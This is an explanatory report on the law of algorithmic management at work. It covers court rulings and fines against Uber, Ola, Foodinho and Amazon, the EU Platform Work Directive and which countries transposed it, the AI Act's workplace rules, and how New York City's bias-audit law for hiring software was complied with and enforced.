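Drivers can also enforce the GDPR themselves. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had their European headquarters for data purposes in Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and Portugal sued them there. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers. Some drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the apps managed them. Others wanted to know why Uber had deactivated them for alleged fraud.

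The Amsterdam district court rejected most of the claims against Uber in March 2021. Uber had said that specialist staff investigated suspected fraud and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated a driver. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the outcome. It found too little evidence that these employees had made a real contribution, and said the human role in the deactivations was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

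The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain how it used automated systems to match drivers with passengers and set fares. Ola had to explain its fraud probability scores and the driver profiles it used in allocating work. Both companies had objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept that as a reason to leave drivers without an explanation. A company can still keep the exact formula secret if it describes the main factors and their effect on the driver.

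The drivers did not immediately get the explanations after winning the case. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied in the cases of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties. Few drivers could pursue a company through two courts and then back to the first without an organisation behind them. Each driver also receives only their own data, which a group such as Worker Info Exchange then has to combine.

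The Dutch fines on Uber covered more people. The smallest, in 2023, concerned drivers' right of access to their data. Uber had made the request form hard to find in its app and had not stated clearly how long it kept the data. The largest, in August 2026, punished deactivations like those the Amsterdam drivers had contested. The fines were still in dispute that month, so the appeal court's ruling has so far given drivers more certainty.

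### Amazon's warehouses in France

The French authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023 for the way it monitored warehouse workers. Employees used handheld scanners to record each item they handled, and the software turned the scans into measures of speed and inactivity. CNIL objected to three of them in particular:

- scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon treated as a possible error;
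- a break in scanning of ten minutes or more;
- shorter interruptions of between one and ten minutes at certain moments of the day.

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed data from the scanners to run its warehouses and help employees who were struggling. But it thought that measuring interruptions so precisely could force employees to justify every pause. It also considered 31 days too long to keep all the data and the resulting statistics, since weekly totals would have been enough to assess and train staff. Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

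In this case, CNIL relied mainly on the rules that a company must have a legitimate reason for using data and must not use more than it needs, rather than on Article 22. The monitoring could therefore be unlawful even if supervisors read the measures and decided for themselves what to do. This approach may be more useful against conventional employers, whose software usually advises a manager, than trying to prove that no human took part.

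### How long the cases take, and which authority decides

The first case against Foodinho took almost two years from inspection to fine, and the fine was upheld on appeal two years later. The French drivers who complained about Uber waited six years for the largest fine. These proceedings are too slow for a rider who has lost an account and needs an answer within days. Fines go to the state, so workers who want compensation have to sue separately.

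The size of the fines is hard to judge. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, ranks Foodinho's €5 million fourth among 213 fines in its employment category. That may still be cheap for a company that belongs to a multinational group, particularly if the system at issue saves it from employing dispatchers. A fine based on a percentage of worldwide turnover is a greater risk for a company like Uber.

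When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU base normally takes the lead, which is why the French complaint ended in a Dutch fine. Foodinho tried to use this rule to move its case to Spain, but Italy's Court of Cassation held that the Italian authority could act because Foodinho, an Italian company, made its own contracts with riders and managed their data. Under the Platform Work Directive, data-protection authorities will also help to enforce the new rules on algorithms.

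After the 2024 order, campaigners asked unions in countries such as Germany, Romania and Portugal to build on the Italian decision without repeating the investigation. They made the request in *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Much of Glovo's software is the same across countries, but the settings differ. The rating that was left over and unused in Italy belonged to a different business model that Glovo ran in other countries, so unions there would still need someone to examine the local system.

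## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require, and who has put it into law?

In the data-protection cases, platforms could argue that a person had taken part in a decision, and the investigations took years. The EU's Platform Work Directive makes that argument harder because it also covers software that only supports a decision. It allows only a human to suspend or dismiss someone, and it requires platforms to answer complaints within two weeks. But only four of the 27 member states adopted the necessary laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026, so most EU couriers and drivers cannot yet use these rights.

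### Whom the Directive covers

The final text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to companies that organise paid work for customers through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It covers online jobs, such as tagging images, as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It does not cover holiday rental sites and other services that mainly share assets, or most ordinary employers, however much software they use.

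The rules on algorithms and personal data protect everyone who works through a platform, including people who really are self-employed. Other rules protect only employees. For example, a platform must check whether its software puts employees' health at risk, and may not use that software to put undue pressure on them.

### When the presumption of employment applies

Each country's law defines the "direction and control" that triggers the presumption. Workers and their unions can start a case, and an authority that suspects misclassification must act on its own initiative. Countries may not design the presumption to make it harder for workers to prove their status.

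How much the presumption of employment helps workers depends on how many facts they must show to trigger it. Wolt's head of public policy for the Baltics complained that Estonia's draft law seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work was paid, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. He wanted the presumption to cover only work under the platform's management and control, as the Employment Contracts Act defines them. The Directive also requires signs of control, so part of his objection was reasonable. But the presumption would not help a courier who first had to prove control in the full legal sense, because that proof would already win her case.

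For existing contracts, the presumption applies only to the period from 2 December 2026, as in Italy's decree. It also does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a country extends it to them. Without that extension, officials claiming contributions like those Glovo faces in Spain would still have to prove employment.

### Data that platforms may not use

The Directive bans some uses of data outright, even if the worker agrees. A platform's automated systems may not:

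- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or a union;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether someone will use a fundamental right, such as joining a union or going on strike;
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or religion;
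- identify a person by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

These bans apply from the start of recruitment. The third would have covered Foodinho's tracking of Italian riders who had closed the app. The last would probably still allow a platform to compare a rider's selfie with an earlier photo of the same rider, if data-protection law allows it.

The bans would not have stopped the Deliveroo ranking that a Bologna court ruled against. That software penalised strikers without identifying them as strikers, so it neither predicted nor inferred anything about them. The Directive addresses such cases by requiring a review at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the review finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or dropping it.

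### What workers and unions can find out

The platform must give workers a short written description of the systems that directly affect them by their first day. The description must include the main parameters, their relative importance and the possible reasons for closing an account. Under this rule, Foodinho would have had to tell riders in Florence that the number of deliveries counted for more than customers' ratings. It might not have had to give the exact percentages, because the Directive requires only the parameters' "relative importance".

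Workers' representatives get a full description of a system before the platform introduces it or changes it in a way that affects working conditions. They can also see the platform's assessment of data-protection risks and ask for workers' average hours and income. Workers can take their ratings to another platform, which may make it easier to leave one that treats them badly.

The Directive does not stop software from setting pay. Savickas (2026) reported in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* that Lithuania's government disagreed in June 2026 over whether a human or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. Under the Directive, pricing is an automated decision that the platform must explain on request. A courier in Arjun's position could therefore ask why the app had offered him a low price. He would have no right to see what it offered other riders, so comparing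 offers would still depend on a union or on riders sharing their data.

### What a deactivated courier could demand

Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on Monday, 1 March 2027, because it suspects that she has let someone else use the account. Her contract says she is self-employed. The table compares her position under the GDPR and ordinary labour law with her position in a country that has transposed the Directive.

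| What she wants | Before | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | Request her data, which can take a month | A written statement of reasons by 1 March |
| Someone to talk to | A right only if software alone made the decision | A contact person with the authority to explain the decision |
| A review | A right only if software alone made the decision | A reasoned written reply within two weeks of her request |
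| Her account back | Complain to an authority or sue | Correction within two weeks if the closure infringed her rights, or compensation if correction is impossible |
| A wage and sick pay | Prove in court that she is an employee | Show signs of control, which the platform must then rebut |

Read literally, the Directive can require a platform to correct an unlawful decision before it has to reply to a request for review. If she asks for a review on 8 March, the platform has two weeks to reply, until 22 March. But the two weeks for correcting an unlawful decision run from the decision itself, so they end on 15 March. The platform does not have to reopen her account while she waits, so she could lose two or three weeks' income even if she wins.

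Platforms could also meet the rule that a human must decide only on paper, by having an employee approve every account closure the software suggests. The Directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these employees for doing that job. A court could also apply the reasoning of the Amsterdam judges who found Uber's human checks largely symbolic. The Directive makes no exception for short security blocks, so Italy's rule allowing automatic blocks of up to 72 hours may be open to challenge.

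A self-employed courier may also be denied the rights to an explanation and a review, because they do not apply to "business users", a category from a 2019 EU regulation on traders who reach consumers through online platforms. That regulation has its own rules on notice and reasons, but a platform might claim that a courier is a business user to avoid having to reply within two weeks.

Under the Directive, a union can also take the dispute to court on the courier's behalf. Judges can order the platform to hand over confidential evidence, including trade secrets, as long as they protect it. The platform must provide a private channel for workers to contact one another, which should make it easier to find others with the same problem.

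### Who can fine a platform

Data-protection authorities enforce the rules on banned data, information, human oversight and review, as far as they concern personal data. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum for the most serious breaches. Each country sets the other penalties and chooses who imposes them. The Directive requires only that these penalties be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate".

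Countries have interpreted those words differently. A bill in Luxembourg would set fines of €1,000 to €25,000 per worker, which the authorities could double for repeat offences, according to Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive*. The labour inspectorate and the data-protection authority would share enforcement, and in serious cases they could stop the work. A first breach affecting 100 couriers could cost a platform up to €2.5 million under the bill, compared with at most €60,000 under Italy's decree. Italy's data-protection authority could still impose a much larger fine if the breach involved personal data.

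### The four countries that adopted laws on time

Only four member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in EUobserver. Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted only three in an article published on 1 December, the day Lithuania's parliament voted.

| Country | Stage | What is known of the law |
|---|---|---|
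| Italy | In force since 2 December 2026 | Covers all kinds of platform work and puts the burden of proof on the platform |
| Slovakia | President signed it in October 2026 | Platforms must notify the labour inspectorate and report workers' numbers, income and hours |
| Estonia | Passed by 20 November 2026 | Platforms must explain automated decisions, and workers have more ways to contest them |
| Lithuania | Passed on 1 December 2026 and due to apply from January | Makes it easier to establish employment and requires human oversight of automated decisions |

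The count covers adopted laws, but the Directive required laws to be in force by 2 December. Lithuania's changes take effect in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, so Lithuania is also technically late, by a few weeks.

The four laws also differ in how far they go. Lithuania's parliament voted 93 to 3 for the changes, with 10 abstentions. The chair of the human rights committee said the country had gone slightly beyond the minimum, according to *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, a parliamentary press release carried by ELTA. Another senior member conceded that the law did not achieve everything its drafters had planned.

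Platforms in Slovakia will have to report their activity to the National Labour Inspectorate, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). Inspectors should therefore at least know which companies the law covers without having to search for them.

Estonia's economic affairs ministry aimed to transpose only the minimum, according to ERR News' *Bolt*. Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, had lobbied hard against the Directive and at one point even drafted a version of the government's position. The company now says the law will change little for it. Wolt also expected to carry on as before, according to *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026), an August report in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. EAKL's *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* records that the draft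 law required a human to make important decisions about accounts, so the companies may believe that they already comply. They may also expect few couriers to claim employment, since the presumption of employment has no effect until a worker, a union or an authority starts a case.

Some of the late countries already meet part of the Directive. According to Haász, Malta and Cyprus have laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia meet some of the Directive's provisions. About ten others had finished consulting unions and employers or had published plans.

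### How the unfinished laws differ

Czechia was still drafting a separate Platform Work Act in August 2026, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. The draft would require platforms that employ workers in the country to register with the State Labour Inspection Office, wherever the platforms are based, and would create a presumption of employment for workers. Szabová expected the main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. In March, the planned date was December 2026, according to Šedová (2026) in *The Czech Republic is preparing a law on platform work*.

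Germany had not published a draft by the start of December. The debate there has gone further than in Czechia in one respect: the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, wants platforms to employ food couriers directly. If Germany adopted this, platforms there could not hire couriers through another company, while Czech platforms still could.

Finland's government submitted its bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). A working group of officials, unions and employers had produced an earlier version without reaching agreement, as the government acknowledged in Valtioneuvosto's *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (2026). Under that version, the presumption would apply only when an authority examined a case and would not bind platforms directly, according to Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa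 parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026). The union confederations SAK and STTK recorded their dissent.

The Directive partly supports the Finnish government's position, because it also describes the presumption as a rule for administrative and court proceedings. But the presumption has to apply in all such proceedings that concern a worker's status. Demokraatti's *PAM kritisoi lakiluonnosta* (2026) reports that the chair of PAM, the service workers' union, thought the drafters had aimed to meet the Directive's wording so narrowly that nothing would really change. Couriers would still pay for illness and injury themselves.

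### Why most governments are late

Unions mostly blame governments' willingness to accommodate platforms. In Greece, where the government was putting a bill to a vote around the deadline, unions accused it of using every bit of leeway in the companies' favour, according to ERT Open's *Delivery* (2026). Unions elsewhere warn that governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, Stawiska reports. Under one clause, the Directive is not a valid reason for reducing the protection that platform workers already have. That clause may be hard to enforce, because a government can give another reason.

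The European Trade Union Confederation asked ministers in September 2025 to work with unions on the new laws as soon as possible (*Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive*, 2025). Involving unions and employers also takes time, as Finland's divided working group shows. The employment lawyers Parekh and Bell add that some countries may find it difficult to fit the presumption and the stricter rules on automated systems into their law. In Lithuania, the difficulty was within the government.

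In Estonia, the platforms publicly objected more to the law's content than to its timing. Wolt wanted a narrower presumption, and Bolt wanted to keep its way of working. Delay still benefits them, because workers can make little use of the presumption until it is in national law.

*Zero for 27* (2026), a post on the blog Thoughts of European, argues that delay works as a veto, since any government can undo a shared decision by doing nothing. No government voted against the Directive when the Council adopted it in October 2024, and only Germany abstained (De La Feld, 2024, *The EU directive on riders and digital workers passes its final hurdle*). But governments have also been slow with EU law unrelated to platforms. Only three met the 7 June 2026 deadline for new pay transparency rules, and nearly half had not even published a draft (Delpero, 2026, *Only three European countries meet deadline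 for new pay transparency rules*). Resistance to the Directive may explain why particular countries are late, but it probably doesn't explain why as many as 23 are.

### How subcontracting can empty the presumption

The presumption of employment helps a courier whose contract wrongly describes her as self-employed. It does little for couriers who work for a delivery firm hired by the platform, because they are already correctly classified as the firm's employees. The platform's app still assigns their orders, sets their pace and can close their accounts, but their legal claims for wages, holidays and sick pay are against the firm.

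If the firm owes a courier €3,000 in wages and has no money, she can win in court and still receive nothing. If the platform closes her account, the firm may have no other work for her and may be unable to explain a decision it did not make. The presumption of employment does not help her against the firm, which already employs her. She would have to show that the platform is her real employer, which is a much more complicated case.

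In Germany, subcontracting has become the main dispute about food delivery. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, treat it as a structural problem of the industry. Even Lieferando, the German brand of Just Eat Takeaway, which had employed its riders directly, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs and hand some deliveries to outside companies. The Bundesrat sees an "urgent need for action" on working conditions and called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. It suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour. Germany set a precedent in 2021, when it banned large meat companies from using subcontractors for slaughtering and cutting after scandals over working conditions.

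The Directive itself does not ban subcontracting. In its preamble, the EU recognises that subcontracting chains blur responsibility and that workers in them face the same risks as those who contract directly with the platform. Article 3 requires countries to give both groups the same protection. One way to do this is joint and several liability, under which the courier could claim the whole €3,000 from either company. But the Directive requires this only "where appropriate", so a government could choose a weaker measure.

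A ban would also exclude subcontractors that are established logistics companies paying regular wages, including two that the October agreement between Uber Eats and Spanish unions relies on. Joint liability would let such companies continue while making the platform responsible if they fail to pay. The courier would still not learn why she lost her account unless the law also gave her the right to demand an explanation from the platform. The Commission must review the Directive by 2 December 2029 and pay particular attention to the use of intermediaries.

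### What the Commission can do about late countries

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It had supported them for two years through an expert group and workshops. It can next open an infringement procedure by sending a government a letter of formal notice, followed by a reasoned opinion if the reply does not satisfy it. It can then take the country to the EU's Court of Justice and, if the government has not reported its national measures, ask for a fine straight away.

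Simet and Bacciarelli give examples of such fines, all from 2025. The court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers. For late laws on work-life balance, Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day, Belgium €2.4 million and Ireland €1.5 million.

These fines are small and come late. Germany's was about 40 cents per resident and came more than three years after the whistleblower deadline of December 2021. In Poland, an opinion piece, Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), warns that the government is exposing the country to severe penalties, but other countries' experience suggests that these will not come soon. Delay also has costs beyond fines. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that false self-employment on platforms costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. They also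 cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. France's labour minister has admitted that the country will miss the deadline.

If a country is late in putting the Directive into law, a courier there cannot enforce it directly against a platform. Directives bind governments, and the Court of Justice does not let people enforce them directly against private companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and a worker who loses money because of the delay may be able to claim damages from the state. Both routes require a lawsuit, which the Directive's presumption of employment was meant to make easier.

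The European Commission may find it harder to act against a country that passes a weak law than against one that passes none. It can easily see that Germany has no draft, but to challenge a narrow presumption of employment in Estonia or Finland, it would have to examine the wording and probably wait to see how courts apply it.

### What protects workers outside platforms

The Directive does not cover a warehouse worker whose employer ranks staff by speed, or a job applicant rejected by software. Besides the GDPR and national laws, the main law that covers them is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies to employers of every kind.

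Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software that judges from agents' voices whether they are bored or angry. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so a system that detects drowsy lorry drivers is still legal. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to software that analyses the tone of employees' emails. By contrast, the Directive stops platforms from processing any personal data about workers' emotions.

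The Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. Developers must test and document these systems. Employers must assign trained people to oversee them, and must inform workers and their representatives before using one. A developer may decide that its tool is not high-risk because it performs only a minor or preparatory task, which creates a problem similar to null compliance. Tools that profile people cannot use this exemption, so most software that ranks workers or applicants should not qualify.

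These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, a year after the Directive's deadline. Until then, the ban on inferring emotions is the Act's main protection for employees against AI at work.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a general law on algorithmic management for all workers. It wanted rights similar to those in the Directive, including information about the systems, consultation and a human decision on matters such as dismissal and pay. Such a law would also cover software without AI, which the AI Act leaves out. The same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management and subcontracting among the topics. The Commission's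 page *Future of Work in Europe* also refers to guidance on algorithmic management, but guidance cannot give warehouse workers a right to an explanation.

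## Did New York City's hiring audit law make employers audit?

The EU will not apply its high-risk rules for hiring software until December 2027, but New York City has regulated such software since July 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. In late 2023 researchers and students at Cornell University looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. It is harder to tell what the other 373 were doing.

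### What an employer has to do

The bias audit compares how a tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer's CV-screening software advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

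If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the department's second example, software rates applicants for "culture fit", and 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants. This gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58.

That is far below 0.8, the level below which the four-fifths rule suggests adverse impact. The employer in the example could still use the tool without breaking Local Law 144, which only requires it to have the audit done and publish the result. Other laws against discrimination continue to apply. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software disadvantages older applicants.

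The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each group. The summary must stay there until six months after the employer last uses the tool. Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, which keeps no public register of them.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. They can put the notice on their website or in the job advertisement, or send it by post or email. The notice must explain which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and how to ask for a different selection process. The department's rules do not require employers to agree to that request, although some law firms describe it as a right to opt out.

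The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and it can accumulate daily. *Null Compliance*, the Cornell study, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the maximum could be much higher. According to the study, applicants cannot sue under the law over a missing audit, so they depend on the department to act.

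### How the rules narrowed the law

The council wrote the law to cover software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. "Substantially assist" could describe almost any ranking that a recruiter looks at. The department's rules limit the phrase to three cases:

- the employer relies solely on the software's output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
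- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The law also covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or their weights. A formula whose weights a manager set by hand is therefore outside the law, even if the manager set them to discriminate. Foodinho argued unsuccessfully in Italy that people had chosen the parameters of its score, but the same argument could exempt a hiring tool in New York.

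*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the narrow definition to lobbying. The researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023, and those who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken the definition. The researchers also analysed 46 public comments from January 2023, the last round of consultation. Vendors and job platforms called the law too broad, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil-society groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves.

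The department kept the test, but the January comments cannot be the reason for its wording, because the department's December 2022 draft, New York City's *Proposed Rule Amendments*, already contained the phrase "rely solely". If industry influenced the definition, it probably did so earlier. The department revised the definition that December "to ensure greater focus", after hearing from employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups. It also had limited room to do what the civil-society groups asked, because the phrase came from the council's law, which an agency can interpret but not rewrite.

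Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil-society side. Industry did not win everything. The city kept the independent auditor and the ten-day notice, and it widened the definition of artificial intelligence in the final version. NYU Langone, a hospital group, had asked for an exemption for health care, objecting that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. In a comment posted with the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them.

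### When a recruiter makes the final choice

Suppose 300 people apply for a job in Manhattan, software ranks their CVs, and a recruiter picks six to interview. Whether the employer needs an audit depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking.

| What the recruiter does | Is an audit required? |
|---|---|
| Opens only the top 30 CVs | Yes, because the ranking alone ruled out 270 people |
| Reads all 300, counting the ranking for 40% and experience and the cover letter for 30% each | Yes, because the ranking counts for most |
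| Reads all 300, counting experience for 40% and the ranking and the cover letter for 30% each | No |
| Rejects an applicant, then invites her because the software ranked her third | Yes, because the ranking overruled the recruiter |

The department's example supports the first answer. In it, software that screens CVs needs an audit even though a person makes the final hiring decision. But the employer might reply that the recruiter was free to open all 300 CVs and sometimes read further down the list. Few recruiters assign percentages to what they read, and the same recruiter may be more thorough on a quiet day, but the applicant in 31st place gets the same rejection email in any case.

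The New York test is in one respect broader than Italy's rule on "fully automated" systems, because an employer can need an audit even if a person considers other information, as long as the ranking counts for more than anything else. Both laws have the weakness of depending on facts about the employer's internal routine that outsiders cannot see. Two companies could license the same product and only one would need an audit. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the New York law was "too open for interpretation" on which systems it covers. Other auditors said clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money.

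### What the students found

The *Null Compliance* researchers wanted to know what a job applicant could find out. They drew their sample mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers. They trained 155 students for an hour and gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The researchers then checked the results, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

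| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Large employers had posted so many similar documents, such as privacy notices and diversity reports, that only 31% of the records students took for possible bias audits were audits. Some companies stated in their notices that they did not use AEDTs or did not rely on them alone. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT.

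The sample is not typical of New York's employers, because companies that hire Cornell graduates tend to offer professional jobs. The share with audits may be too high, because the researchers added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study that summer. The number of notices may be too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices sent only to applicants.

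### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The researchers rejected the conclusion that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, and coined the term "null compliance" for the problem. They listed seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The right-hand column shows how the department's rules apply to each.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
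| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It had an audit done but is keeping the result private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit must still be online |
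| It posted the documents where applicants can hardly find them | Probably, because they must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Outsiders cannot tell a company that uses no hiring software from one that is hiding a bad audit result. A public register of audits would solve only part of this problem, because an employer that considers itself exempt would not register.

The city could reduce the uncertainty by making the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer does with the result, as the researchers suggest. All four recruiters in the Manhattan example would then need an audit.

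### Evasion, exemption or giving up the software

Some evidence suggests that employers evaded the law. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer removed its audit before the Cornell study began, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

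Employers have a motive to keep audit results private, because lawyers and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission use the same figures to look for discrimination. A company with a bad result can either risk a city fine or publish evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more, and its lawyers might advise it to risk the fine. Publishing a good result also carries some risk, since a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a discrimination claim.

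Other employers consider themselves exempt, and they may well be right. Of the 26 that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Those replies are hard to check, and an employer knowingly breaking the law had little reason to answer. But Groves and colleagues knew of no hiring tool on the market that fully replaced human judgement, so under the department's rules almost every employer can at least argue that it is exempt.

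A third group stopped using the tools. One of the 26 employers said it still used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said that some employers had given up AI in hiring because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Unlike adding a page to a website, dropping the tools changes how an employer hires, but it may not make hiring fairer. Schulman's clients worried that they would miss diverse candidates if they went back to recruiting through alumni associations and word of mouth. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law was most likely to change the industry by making employers reconsider whether they needed the tools, but could not establish whether this reduced discrimination.

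Most of the missing audits among employers that use such software are probably missing because the employer claims, rightly or wrongly, to be exempt. An employer with a plausible claim doesn't need to hide an audit or give up a tool it likes. Some employers may also have wanted an audit but struggled to get one, because the vendor usually holds the data and the law doesn't require vendors to help. One auditor described vendors as the only adversarial party in the process, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements.

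Few more audits have appeared over time. Groves and colleagues found 19 soon after the law took effect, five of them from vendors that did not have to publish any. By September 2024 an online tracker listed about 25 companies, two of which had since taken their reports down. The department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints, and it had taken no enforcement action.

### What the state's auditors found

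In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditors first tested whether a complaint could reach the department. They called 311, the city's hotline, and reported problems with hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The website did not explain how to file such a complaint either. The absence of complaints in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.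 Most applicants also would not have known that software had assessed them.

The state's auditors then repeated some of the department's work. The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but had not used it, and it had not consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

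The 17 findings are potential violations, and a company could contest any of them. They also come from the employers that had done the most to comply. The department took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it reviewed only employers that had published an audit. Unless somebody complained, a company that published nothing therefore ran almost no risk of an official check, while one that published an audit ran some.

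*Null Compliance* had attributed the passive enforcement to the law itself, arguing that it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. They suggested that it look for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, because these sometimes name companies that sell or use hiring software. They also found that the department did not check whether employers renewed their audits each year and had not followed up on its few enforcement actions.

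### The department's reply

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to explain how to file a complaint, track each complaint until it is resolved, consult the technology office and monitor the yearly audits. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. A demonstration could help settle whether an employer needs an audit, because an inspector could watch a recruiter work through a ranked list.

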